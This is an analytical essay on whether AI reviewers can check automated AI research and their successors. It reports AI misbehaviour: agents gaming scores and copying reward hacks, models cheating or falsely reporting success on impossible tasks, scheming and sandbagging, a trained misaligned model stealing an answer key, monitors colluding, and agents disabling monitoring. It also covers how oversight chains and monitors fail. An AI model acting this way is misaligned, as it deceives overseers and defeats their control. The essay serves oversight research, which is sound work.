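| Anthropic's retrospective | Bugs behind claude.ai incidents | About 33% |
| Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 | Bugs that human reviewers caught | 79.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 | Bugs that human reviewers missed | 64.2% |
| Pereira and colleagues, best systems | Defects that escaped review | About 33% |
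| Pereira and colleagues, Gemini Code Assist | Defects that escaped review | 8.1% |

Reading an AI reviewer's comments is a poor way to judge it. AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool missed more than 90% of the known defects. An engineer reading those comments would probably trust the tool. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to test AI reviewers on known defects before using them, and to let them assist human reviewers rather than decide which code to merge.

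AI reviewers do worst on large changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' statistical model, a change one standard deviation larger than average had 41% lower odds of a successful review. That would reduce a 72% chance of catching a bug to about 60%. The odds were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required knowledge of other files or of how the program runs. That difference would raise a 60% chance of catching a bug to about 80%.

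This helps explain why the reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two very large company codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. An AI laboratory's code is also private and full of internal conventions, so the company results are probably a better guide to what a reviewer would catch there.

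People and AI reviewers also tend to catch different problems. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. All the bugs in these tests appear to have been accidental, so the results don't show whether an AI reviewer would report a bug that another AI system had planted.

### Critique, debate and smaller parts

A person can usually confirm a bug once a reviewer has pointed to it, but some AI research may be too difficult for people to judge even with that help. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an earlier definition of it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The three main proposals for solving it predate today's agents.

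In critique, one AI system points out specific flaws in another's work, and a person judges each objection. Judging an objection is easier than finding the flaw, just as confirming a wrong step in a calculation is easier than finding it. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code, though it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports. The AI code review now in everyday use grew out of this work. The weakness of critique is that the person has no objection to judge when the critic misses a flaw.

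In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each attacking the weakest point in the other's case, and a human judge decides which one won. The judge needs to follow only the point in dispute rather than the whole problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested it with questions about long stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one.

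Those judges lacked the text, but they could understand any passage that a debater quoted. Someone judging AI research may have all the data and still not understand it. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of question, with weaker AI models as judges. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other questions, such as mathematics, the results were mixed. The evidence for debate is therefore weakest when the judge has all the information but may not understand it, which is when an AI developer would most need debate to work.

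The third proposal is to split a task into parts that people can check. In 2021 Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries were mostly sensible, but they matched human quality for only about 5% of the books.

In the bug tests, AI reviewers caught more bugs in small changes, so splitting a large change should make the bugs within each part easier to find. But the reviewers often missed bugs that depend on code elsewhere, and splitting can create more of these by separating code that fails only in combination. Someone still has to check that the parts work together, which may be the hardest step in the original task.

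Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in 2026 that they knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. Newer evidence covers critique as a training method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe tuning four older methods of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one for the April project. One method trained the strong model to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The best of the four closed only 23% of the gap.

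### When two reviewers miss the same faults

At about $3 a review, a developer can easily afford a second AI reviewer. If each misses 20 of every 100 faults and their misses are unrelated, the second would catch 16 of the 20 faults the first missed, leaving four. If both miss the same faults, the second catches nothing new.

Most cases will be somewhere in between. A standard measure of the overlap, called error consistency, is

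k = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers agree on a fault when both catch it or both miss it. Chance agreement is how often this would happen if their misses were unrelated. For two reviewers who each miss a share m of the faults, the share that both miss works out as

m² + k × m × (1 − m)

| Overlap (k) | Faults both miss, per 100 | Extra faults the second reviewer catches |
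|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A moderate overlap of 0.5 halves the benefit of the second reviewer, and a third or tenth reviewer may add even less. Suppose ten of every 100 faults are of a kind that no copy of a model can recognise, and each copy misses one in nine of the rest at random. One copy misses 20 faults, two together miss about 11, and three or even a thousand together miss about ten.

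Companies might therefore want to use models from different developers, though this may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 130 models on multiple-choice tests, using a refined version of k. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

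The same researchers had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and some of the effect remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test. This is a reason to doubt agents' reviews of their own code, and to expect some of the same bias when a similar model reviews it.

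Goel and colleagues' work dates from February 2025 and tested models that are now well behind, on multiple-choice questions that differ a good deal from code. But the 2026 bug tests offer some support for their findings. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost, while prompting one agent to explore more improved it by 5.8% at 10% more cost. A second reviewer as good as Opus 5, with unrelated misses, would have raised detection by about 20 percentage points. Part of the shortfall may come from counting only the first five findings, which leaves little room to combine the reviewers' lists.

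Human reviewers' misses overlap less with an AI reviewer's. In the same tests, k between the human reviewers and Opus 5 is about 0.15. Of every 1,000 bugs, 179 escaped both, compared with the 141 expected if their misses had been unrelated. On these figures, people are useful as second reviewers even though they catch fewer bugs than the AI.

### Bad work that spreads after a reviewer rejects it

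Agents can also share errors by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. They could submit honest code that failed, report the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass the test, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed.

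In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat in the record, although the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled as rejected by the reviewer. The likely reason is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

The reviewer was right more than 99% of the time, so a developer that measured only its accuracy would miss this problem. Early warnings helped a lot. With no warning, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A reviewer's rare mistakes can therefore do more damage in a team of agents than among agents working alone.

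Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models may rank differently in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The agents that might have copied the cheats were also workers rather than reviewers. Nobody has shown that AI reviewers become more lenient after seeing other reviewers approve bad work.

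### Proofs that a computer can check

None of these problems matters much when a simple program can decide whether the work is right. A proof checker is a small, verified program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this suits AI well because the checker rejects the proof if a model makes up a step, and the model has to try again.

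As with the Navier–Stokes proof, human reviewers can have far less to read. For Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean over 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Experts needed months to verify the original 129-page proof from 1995, but with the Lean version they only have to read the statement of the theorem, which takes one sentence to express.

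Proofs can also be used to check software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The blockchain developer Category reports that formal verification also exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Proofs can expose bugs that a reviewer may overlook because a proof has to cover every case that its statement includes.

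A proof guarantees only what its statement includes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 ways of feeding data into the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash or a memory error. An image library could satisfy such a proof and still display every photograph upside down, because the proof doesn't cover whether the output is correct.

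People still have to read the specification, the formal statement of what the software should do, because no program can confirm that it expresses what its writers meant. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes this as most of the human labour in the company's project, which took dozens of rounds of careful review. The specification of a full cryptographic protocol can run to a thousand lines, but Succinct still found reading the specification much easier than checking every argument by hand. The software that runs a proven program can also fail. The blogger kirancodes tested a proven version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory fault in the Lean system that ran it.

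A developer could use proofs to check some of the code in its research loop. For instance, it could specify that test questions must never enter the training data, and have an AI system prove that the code meets this requirement. But nobody can yet write a formal specification of an honest model or a promising experiment, so checking those still depends on judgement.

### A safety problem with a score

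A numerical score makes research easier to check than judgement alone would, though it proves much less than a formal proof. Anthropic's April project shows how much work goes into the score. As a formula, the share of the gap that the agents closed was

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score)/(best possible score − teacher's score)

The weaker model taught the stronger one. The people running the project chose the models, built the tests, hid the correct answers from the agents and set up a separate server to calculate the scores. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could then try ideas for days without asking anyone whether an idea had worked, and they reached a score of 0.97.

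Agents tried to game even this carefully built score. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On a coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked instead of having the student predict this. Both methods would have raised the score without showing how a weak model can supervise a strong one. Anthropic caught and disqualified these attempts, and its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concludes that people need to inspect both the results and the methods.

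The agents developed their methods on a test of which chat answers people prefer. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. A second method that Anthropic tried recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. At production scale, one method improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that recovered 0.78 in the original tests. The method that recovered 0.97 may therefore never have been tried in production, which makes the failure weaker evidence against it.

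The methods in the August follow-up transferred better. Agents tried to reduce ten faults in models, including deception and excessive flattery, and measured their progress with existing public benchmarks. Their best methods worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the early version's gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version. The follow-up did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training.

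In both projects, the agents could work quickly because people had already decided how to measure success. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in this kind of research to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. Anthropic notes that some faults are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them. Until someone designs one, agents have no score to improve, and AI reviewers have no standard for judging the agents' results.

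## When an AI reviewer can be trusted to check its successors

A trusted reviewer is an AI reviewer for which people have good evidence that they can rely on its verdicts without redoing the check. In a fast research loop, this evidence soon goes out of date because each generation brings a more capable model to check. A developer therefore needs to know both whether a reviewer deserves trust now and whether people can rely on its verdict about a successor they have examined less closely.

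### Competence and honesty

To catch a fault, a reviewer has to find it and then report it. Competence is the ability to find faults, and honesty means reporting the faults it finds. Together they give

chance of catching a fault = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found

A reviewer that finds 99% of faults but conceals a third of them reports only 66%, fewer than a reviewer that finds 80% and reports them all. Honesty also means not inventing objections, which a reviewer could use to reject sound work and so steer research.

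Accuracy on known faults is better evidence of competence than of honesty. A reviewer that points to 95 of 100 planted bugs must be able to find bugs of that kind. But a dishonest reviewer could score just as well, because it has no reason to hide ordinary bugs and might stay silent only about a backdoor planted by another copy of itself. If it would conceal one fault in 10,000, a test with 100 faults has about a 1% chance of including one of those. The reviewer might also recognise the test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded-flaw tests plausibly overstate real detection because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

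The same limit applies to tests on past mistakes, such as Anthropic's test on the bugs behind claude.ai incidents, because a reviewer has no obvious reason to hide accidental bugs.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between judging work and judging the process that produced it. For example, a manager's code review may be thorough enough to catch accidental bugs but not bugs that an employee has hidden. The review can still be enough if the manager has other good reasons to think the employee hasn't hidden any. For an AI reviewer, those reasons would have to come from studying how it behaves in many different situations, or from interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model.

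Carlsmith argues that checks need to be much stricter if a model might be scheming, which means secretly working towards its own goals. A scheming model can design its sabotage to go unnoticed long after the task is over. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so even a low score on a competence test is hard to interpret. Scientists have a good record of catching each other's mistakes, but they have rarely had to catch systematic sabotage by colleagues.

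Recent alignment evaluations failed to distinguish deliberately misaligned models from production ones. One of the misaligned models was Hacker-Opus, which Qi, Wright and colleagues trained on tasks it could cheat on (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). Hacker-Opus seemed aligned when it saw no clear way to earn a reward by misbehaving, but in simulations it attacked other companies' systems to steal an answer key. An AI reviewer like this might report faults faithfully until it could get a better score by approving bad work.

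Models may also become less honest as tasks get too hard for them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests from spring 2026 in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A reviewer that must judge models more capable than itself will often be working near the limit of its ability, and may report checks that it hasn't done properly.

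### The argument for a chain of trust

People may not need to verify every reviewer themselves. They could examine one reviewer thoroughly while it is still weak enough for them to understand, then let it verify the next generation, which verifies the one after that. If every verification is sound, people can rely on the tenth reviewer although they examined only the first. The argument has three premises:

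- People's verification of the first reviewer is sound.
- Each reviewer can judge a model somewhat more capable than itself.
- The chain corrects errors faster than they accumulate.

Clymer defends a version of this argument in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). A developer hands AI agents a task such as building a safe successor, provided that the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. By "trustworthy", Clymer means that the agents' behaviour in tests is representative of their behaviour in real work, in every respect that matters for safety. He argues that agents that start out safe, and are not just pretending to be, will try to stay safe as their work becomes more complex, partly by questioning each other and devising harder tests.

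Clymer's standard compares agents with the people they would replace. People also make mistakes, leak secrets and miss warning signs, so replacing them with better agents reduces the risk. But if human overseers would probably fail at the task, agents could do slightly better and still fail. Clymer accepts this limit and leaves open how safe the whole process would be.

In the discussion of the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He imagined a foundation that wanted to use an AI to check whether its own forecast of human-level AI in 2050 was groundless. If the foundation's judges always gave prizes to reassuring essays, an AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

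Clymer replied that people could reach that point in small steps. An AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher for three months of work could create and check one that does so for six months, which could then create and check one that does so for twelve. At each step, the new model only has to behave well on tasks slightly longer than those it has already done. The main remaining danger is a model that behaves well until it gets the job of building its successor. Clymer thinks people have a better chance of detecting such a model than of judging work far beyond their own ability.

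Another commenter objected that several researchers with three months each can't always do what one can do in six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Clymer conceded that the imitation scheme was only an illustration, and expected that in practice people would train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then add some AI-assisted human oversight at the end. That leaves Yudkowsky's question partly open, because good performance on checkable tasks would have to carry over to questions that people can't check.

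Yudkowsky also compared the chain to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer answered that the people at the start would not control the final models in the sense of making harm impossible. Each reviewer controls its successor during testing, then trusts it to build the next model. The final models would be fully able to misbehave, and people would be relying on them not to. One undetected dishonest reviewer can therefore invalidate every later verdict.

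The best time to verify the first reviewer is while models are still too weak to deceive people well. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of that time were scheming. But by May 2026, METR judged that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues). Hacker-Opus also shows that a misaligned model can already pass ordinary evaluations. A developer that starts a chain of AI reviewers now would need better evidence of the first reviewer's honesty than those evaluations provide.

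### Whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rated players on the Elo scale used in chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

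With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points weaker, it wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, then compared these ratings with its general ability. To measure general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They modeled skill at a game as flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rising linearly with general ability until more ability no longer helps.

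The researchers tested four games:

- In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability made models better Guards but hardly affected their skill as Houdinis. In Mafia, both skills improved, but skill as a Guard improved faster. Only Backdoor Code, the game closest to code review, favoured the Houdini as models improved. In that game, stronger models mainly wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

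Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance of success for a chain in which each model that passes becomes the next Guard. Every Guard has to win, so this chance is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that a Guard could lose.

Whether small steps help depends on how the Guard compares with a Houdini of the same general ability. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first reviewer, and both kinds of skill rise point for point with general ability. The formula then gives these results:

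| Number of steps | Guard and Houdini equally skilled at equal ability | Guard 800 points better at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 88% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 85% |

Five small steps are far safer than one large one if catching faults is much easier than hiding them, but extra steps increase the risk if the two are equally hard. Each reviewer's ability to judge a slightly stronger model is not enough, because a small disadvantage at every step adds up to near-certain failure.

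For a target model 400 points above the first Guard, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success with the best number of steps:

| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the Debate result is poor, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances fall further as the gap widens.

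A real chain could fail less often than nine times in ten, because the researchers told the Houdini at every step to try to escape. If only one new model in 20 were misaligned, most handovers would go well even with a weak Guard. A developer could also give its reviewer help that these Guards lacked, such as access to the other model's internal workings. The researchers ran only single steps and calculated the results for chains, assuming that the steps were independent. The models they tested date from April 2025 or earlier, so the slopes could be different now, and a developer would have to measure them on its own checks.

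### How errors compound and who corrects them

A level of reliability that seems good for one handover may be inadequate for ten. Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of producing a sound reviewer, meaning one competent and honest enough to check its successor. If failures are independent and nobody repairs them, the chain has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of still being sound after ten handovers. With 95% reliability at each handover, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

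Correction can change this result completely. Suppose each handover is 95% reliable, but there is also some chance that someone finds and repairs an unsound reviewer's fault, so that the next reviewer is sound.

| Chance of repair per generation | Sound after 10 handovers | Sound after 100 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 20% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

Without repair, a long enough chain almost certainly fails. With repair, the chance that the current reviewer is sound levels off at

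repair rate/(repair rate + failure rate)

The repair rate has to be well above the failure rate, since equal rates eventually leave only an even chance that the reviewer is sound. Clymer compares a self-correcting chain to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a gentle push but falls out after a hard one, but doesn't know whether alignment behaves this way. Even if it does, an unsound reviewer may approve something dangerous before anyone replaces it. In every row of the table, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten handovers goes wrong.

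Whether a fault can be repaired also likely depends on what kind it is. An honest reviewer with a gap in its knowledge will help people look for the gap, and a more capable successor may notice it. A dishonest reviewer has a reason to prevent its own replacement, and if its successor inherits the dishonesty, the successor's greater ability makes it harder to detect.

This second case is the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which a misaligned model tampers with its successor's training and evaluations. Such a chain would move towards the top row of the table as the chance of repair fell. Pistillo and colleagues add that outside monitoring may not break the cycle, because AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch or collude with them. OpenAI's agents have already launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

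But a misaligned model won't necessarily start such a cycle. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought rewards beyond its current task. Corrupting a successor would not obviously help a model that pursues only a high score on its current task. Such a model could still pass on faults by cheating when it trains or tests its successor, but people would be more likely to correct these faults than ones the model deliberately planned to hide.

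People also disagree about what to do after catching a model that schemes. In the discussion of Clymer's essay, one commenter argued that training the model to stop would mostly teach it to hide its scheming better. Another suggested using the detector only to compare training methods, discarding any model it flags. This should put less pressure on models to fool the detector, although repeated selection could still favour scheming models it misses. Clymer hopes researchers can improve both detectors and training methods by experiment. The first commenter replied that researchers often won't be able to tell whether an experiment removed the scheming or only the signs the detector looks for.

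Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the chain could fail even if every agent were honest. At each handover, agents and people have to combine many experiments into an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming. None of the experiments measures this directly, because nobody can safely give a dangerous model the opportunity to do serious harm. Someone has to judge how well test results and readings of the model's internals predict its behaviour in real use, and people are often wrong about this.

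Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that people find convincing, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

A developer can also underestimate risk by treating related evidence as independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but share an assumption about how AI systems behave. Suppose scheming seemed 50% likely beforehand, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is wrong and the papers are worthless, the chance of scheming is about 5%. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor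 of about 50, even if every paper were honest and carefully done.

Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment the experiment that exposes one may be the release of a misaligned model. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast with research into making AI more capable, where a failed training run costs money but people can try again.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about alignment research that experiments can test, and the evidence so far supports this. In Anthropic's August 2026 project, the agents' methods carried over to larger models, and their best fix for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. The chain of reviewers may therefore be able to correct faults that someone can already measure. The project provides less evidence about faults that no test reveals, which are the most likely to pass from one reviewer to the next.

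### Keeping the reviewer or replacing it

Faster research puts more handovers into each year. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%, if any failed handover means losing control for good:

half-life = time between handovers × ln(0.5)/ln(1 − chance of failure)

If each handover has a 5% chance of failure, the half-life is about 13.5 handovers. That is 3.7 years if each generation takes 100 days, but four and a half months if each takes ten. To keep a half-life of 3.7 years at the faster pace, the developer would have to cut the chance of failure per handover to about 0.5%. If the checks don't improve, speeding up the loop raises the chance of a failure in any given year.

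A developer can keep using a reviewer that people have already examined. Their findings about its honesty remain useful because the model doesn't change, although it may behave differently on new kinds of work. But its competence falls behind that of newer models. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 400-point advantage in the Guard and Houdini game, and each new generation becomes 100 points better at hiding faults. The reviewer's chance of winning falls from 91% to 50% after four generations and to 9% after eight.

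Replacing the reviewer with a newer model restores the reviewer's competence, but people then lack good evidence that it is honest. If they test each new reviewer before accepting its verdicts, they use up the time that delegation was meant to save. If they rely on the old reviewer to approve the new one, they save that time but have to accept the premises of the chain of trust.

Requalifying less often is a compromise. In the example, replacing the reviewer every fourth generation would keep its chance of winning at 64% or higher, if each replacement began with the same 400-point advantage. People would requalify a reviewer a quarter as often, but each time they would have to judge a model four generations ahead of the last one they examined.

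A developer could also pair an old reviewer with a new one. The newer model would look for faults, and the older one, whose honesty people have more reason to trust, would check whether each reported fault is real. As with critique, this would expose false reports, but the older reviewer couldn't tell which faults the newer one had left out.

People could test an AI reviewer's competence fairly quickly with planted faults, if they keep making the faults harder to find. For longer research tasks, Clymer suggests removing a year or two of AI safety research from a model's training data and asking it to rediscover the results. This is expensive, so a developer could do it only occasionally. Carlsmith proposes a related test in which physicists who don't know string theory use an AI to reproduce string theory results that are missing from its training data. Success would be evidence that people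 can get reliable work from an AI in a field they can't judge.

Tests of an AI reviewer's honesty need an adversary. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, helped by other agents, tries to find them. This tests whether a review process can catch deliberately hidden errors, but not whether the reviewer would hide errors without being told to, because the agent in the test is following instructions.

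Carlsmith points out that people can help keep automated research safe without holding it up, by examining work as agents produce it and stepping in only when they find a problem. In the same way, a new AI reviewer could start work while people were still requalifying it. This saves the most time when the reviewer proves sound, but if it proves dishonest, people would have to recheck everything it had approved in the meantime, including any model that had already started building its successor.

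## Whether delegated checking keeps the cost of care proportional

The case for delegated checking depends on AI reviewers speeding up along with the systems whose work they check. If a check takes a tenth as long as the work today, it should still take a tenth as long when both are a hundred times faster. The time spent on care would then stay proportional to the time spent on the work. A careful lineage of AI systems would be slowed by the same proportion in every generation, rather than by a larger one each time.

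Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively accepted this argument and expect to hand safety work to AI once AI systems can improve themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, says the companies fear humanity would otherwise get "left in the dust". The *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two feedback loops. More capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI, but it also speeds up alignment research and other work that keeps AI safe. The burden of care stays proportional only if safety work speeds up as much as capability research does.

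### The cost in calendar time

Suppose AI reviewers need a fraction k of the time the work takes, and people still need h days for the residual human check, the part they have not delegated. The careful developer's cycle is then w + kw + h days, while a rival that skips the checks needs only w. Dividing one by the other gives

careful cycle/rival's cycle = 1 + k + h/w

In the original example, ten days of human checks followed 90 days of work, and each new model made the work three times faster. Suppose the developer gives nine of those ten days of checking to AI reviewers, so that k = 0.1 and h = 1.

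| Generation | Work (days) | AI checks (days) | Human check (days) | Multiple of the rival's cycle | Multiple without delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.0 | 10 |

Delegation saves no time in the first generation, but in the fifth it cuts the careful developer's cycle from 11.1 days to 2.2. The multiple still rises at an increasing rate, and would reach 3.8 in the sixth generation and 9.2 in the seventh. Cutting the human time to a tenth therefore postpones the problem by about two generations, and cutting it to a hundredth would postpone it by about four.

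The human check would have to get shorter as fast as the work does to end the problem. A one-day check takes a ninetieth as long as the first generation's work. For the fifth generation, the same fraction is about 18 minutes, and few people could make an informed decision about a new model in that time.

The other solution is to let the new model start work once the AI reviewers approve it, while people check it in parallel. The multiple would then stay at 1.1 for all five generations, because one day of human checking fits into the 1.2 days that the fifth generation takes to build and check. In the sixth, building and AI checks take less than half a day, so human checking becomes the bottleneck again. The new model would also be building its successor with only the AI reviewers' approval until people finish checking it.

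Even if h were zero, the careful developer could fall more generations behind over time. With k = 0.1, it would finish every generation 10% later than the rival. Its lag would grow from nine days in the first generation to 13.4 in the fifth, and never reach 14. But the generations are getting shorter, so a lag of about the same length covers more of them. When the rival finishes its fifth generation on day 134, the careful developer has finished only two. If the competition depends on whose models are more capable on a given date, a constant percentage delay can still be a large disadvantage.

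### Time and computing power

The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system. It divides these costs into worse performance, development costs such as computing and researchers' time, and delayed deployment. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes a similar distinction. It says that training advanced AI systems to have human values would be fairly competitive on cost but not on date, because it would be harder to get working. Delegated checking tends to be the reverse, using a lot of computing power but little time.

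In the bug tests by Yang and colleagues, a review by Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 changes would cost about $30,000, whether one copy did it in 69 days or 10,000 copies did it in ten minutes.

AI can also do checks that would be impossible for people. At Anthropic, a monitoring system examines agents' actions before they carry them out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August. If each check took a second, and the roughly 30,000 agents at work shared a billion decisions equally, monitoring would add about nine hours to each agent's month, or just over 1% of the month.

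Some checks can't be split up this way. An evaluation that follows an agent through a three-day task takes three days no matter how many machines are used, though it should get shorter as agents get faster.

Using computing power for checking can also delay research. If chips limit research and a developer moves 20% of its research chips to checking, the same research takes 25% longer. If the developer instead uses chips that were serving customers, research can continue at full speed, but the company loses revenue.

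Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, analyses this choice for safety research in general. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving power from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time at each stage but also delays the better services that customers would get at the end. Which source harms customers less depends on how much finishing the research would improve those services.

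When Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, safety research done mostly early on, using chips diverted from customers, reduced it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, so they don't predict actual risk. But they show that a developer could use computing power to reduce risk considerably without slowing its own research, provided that it can divert enough chips from customers and that more computing produces more safety.

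### Whether checking stays cheap as work gets harder

The fraction k is the cost of checking divided by the cost of the work, so it can rise even while checking gets cheaper. If AI made a piece of research ten times cheaper to produce but only twice as cheap to check, a k of 0.1 would rise to 0.5. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that the cost of producing a scientific paper has already fallen much more than the cost of verifying it, partly because automated tools still find too few of the significant errors.

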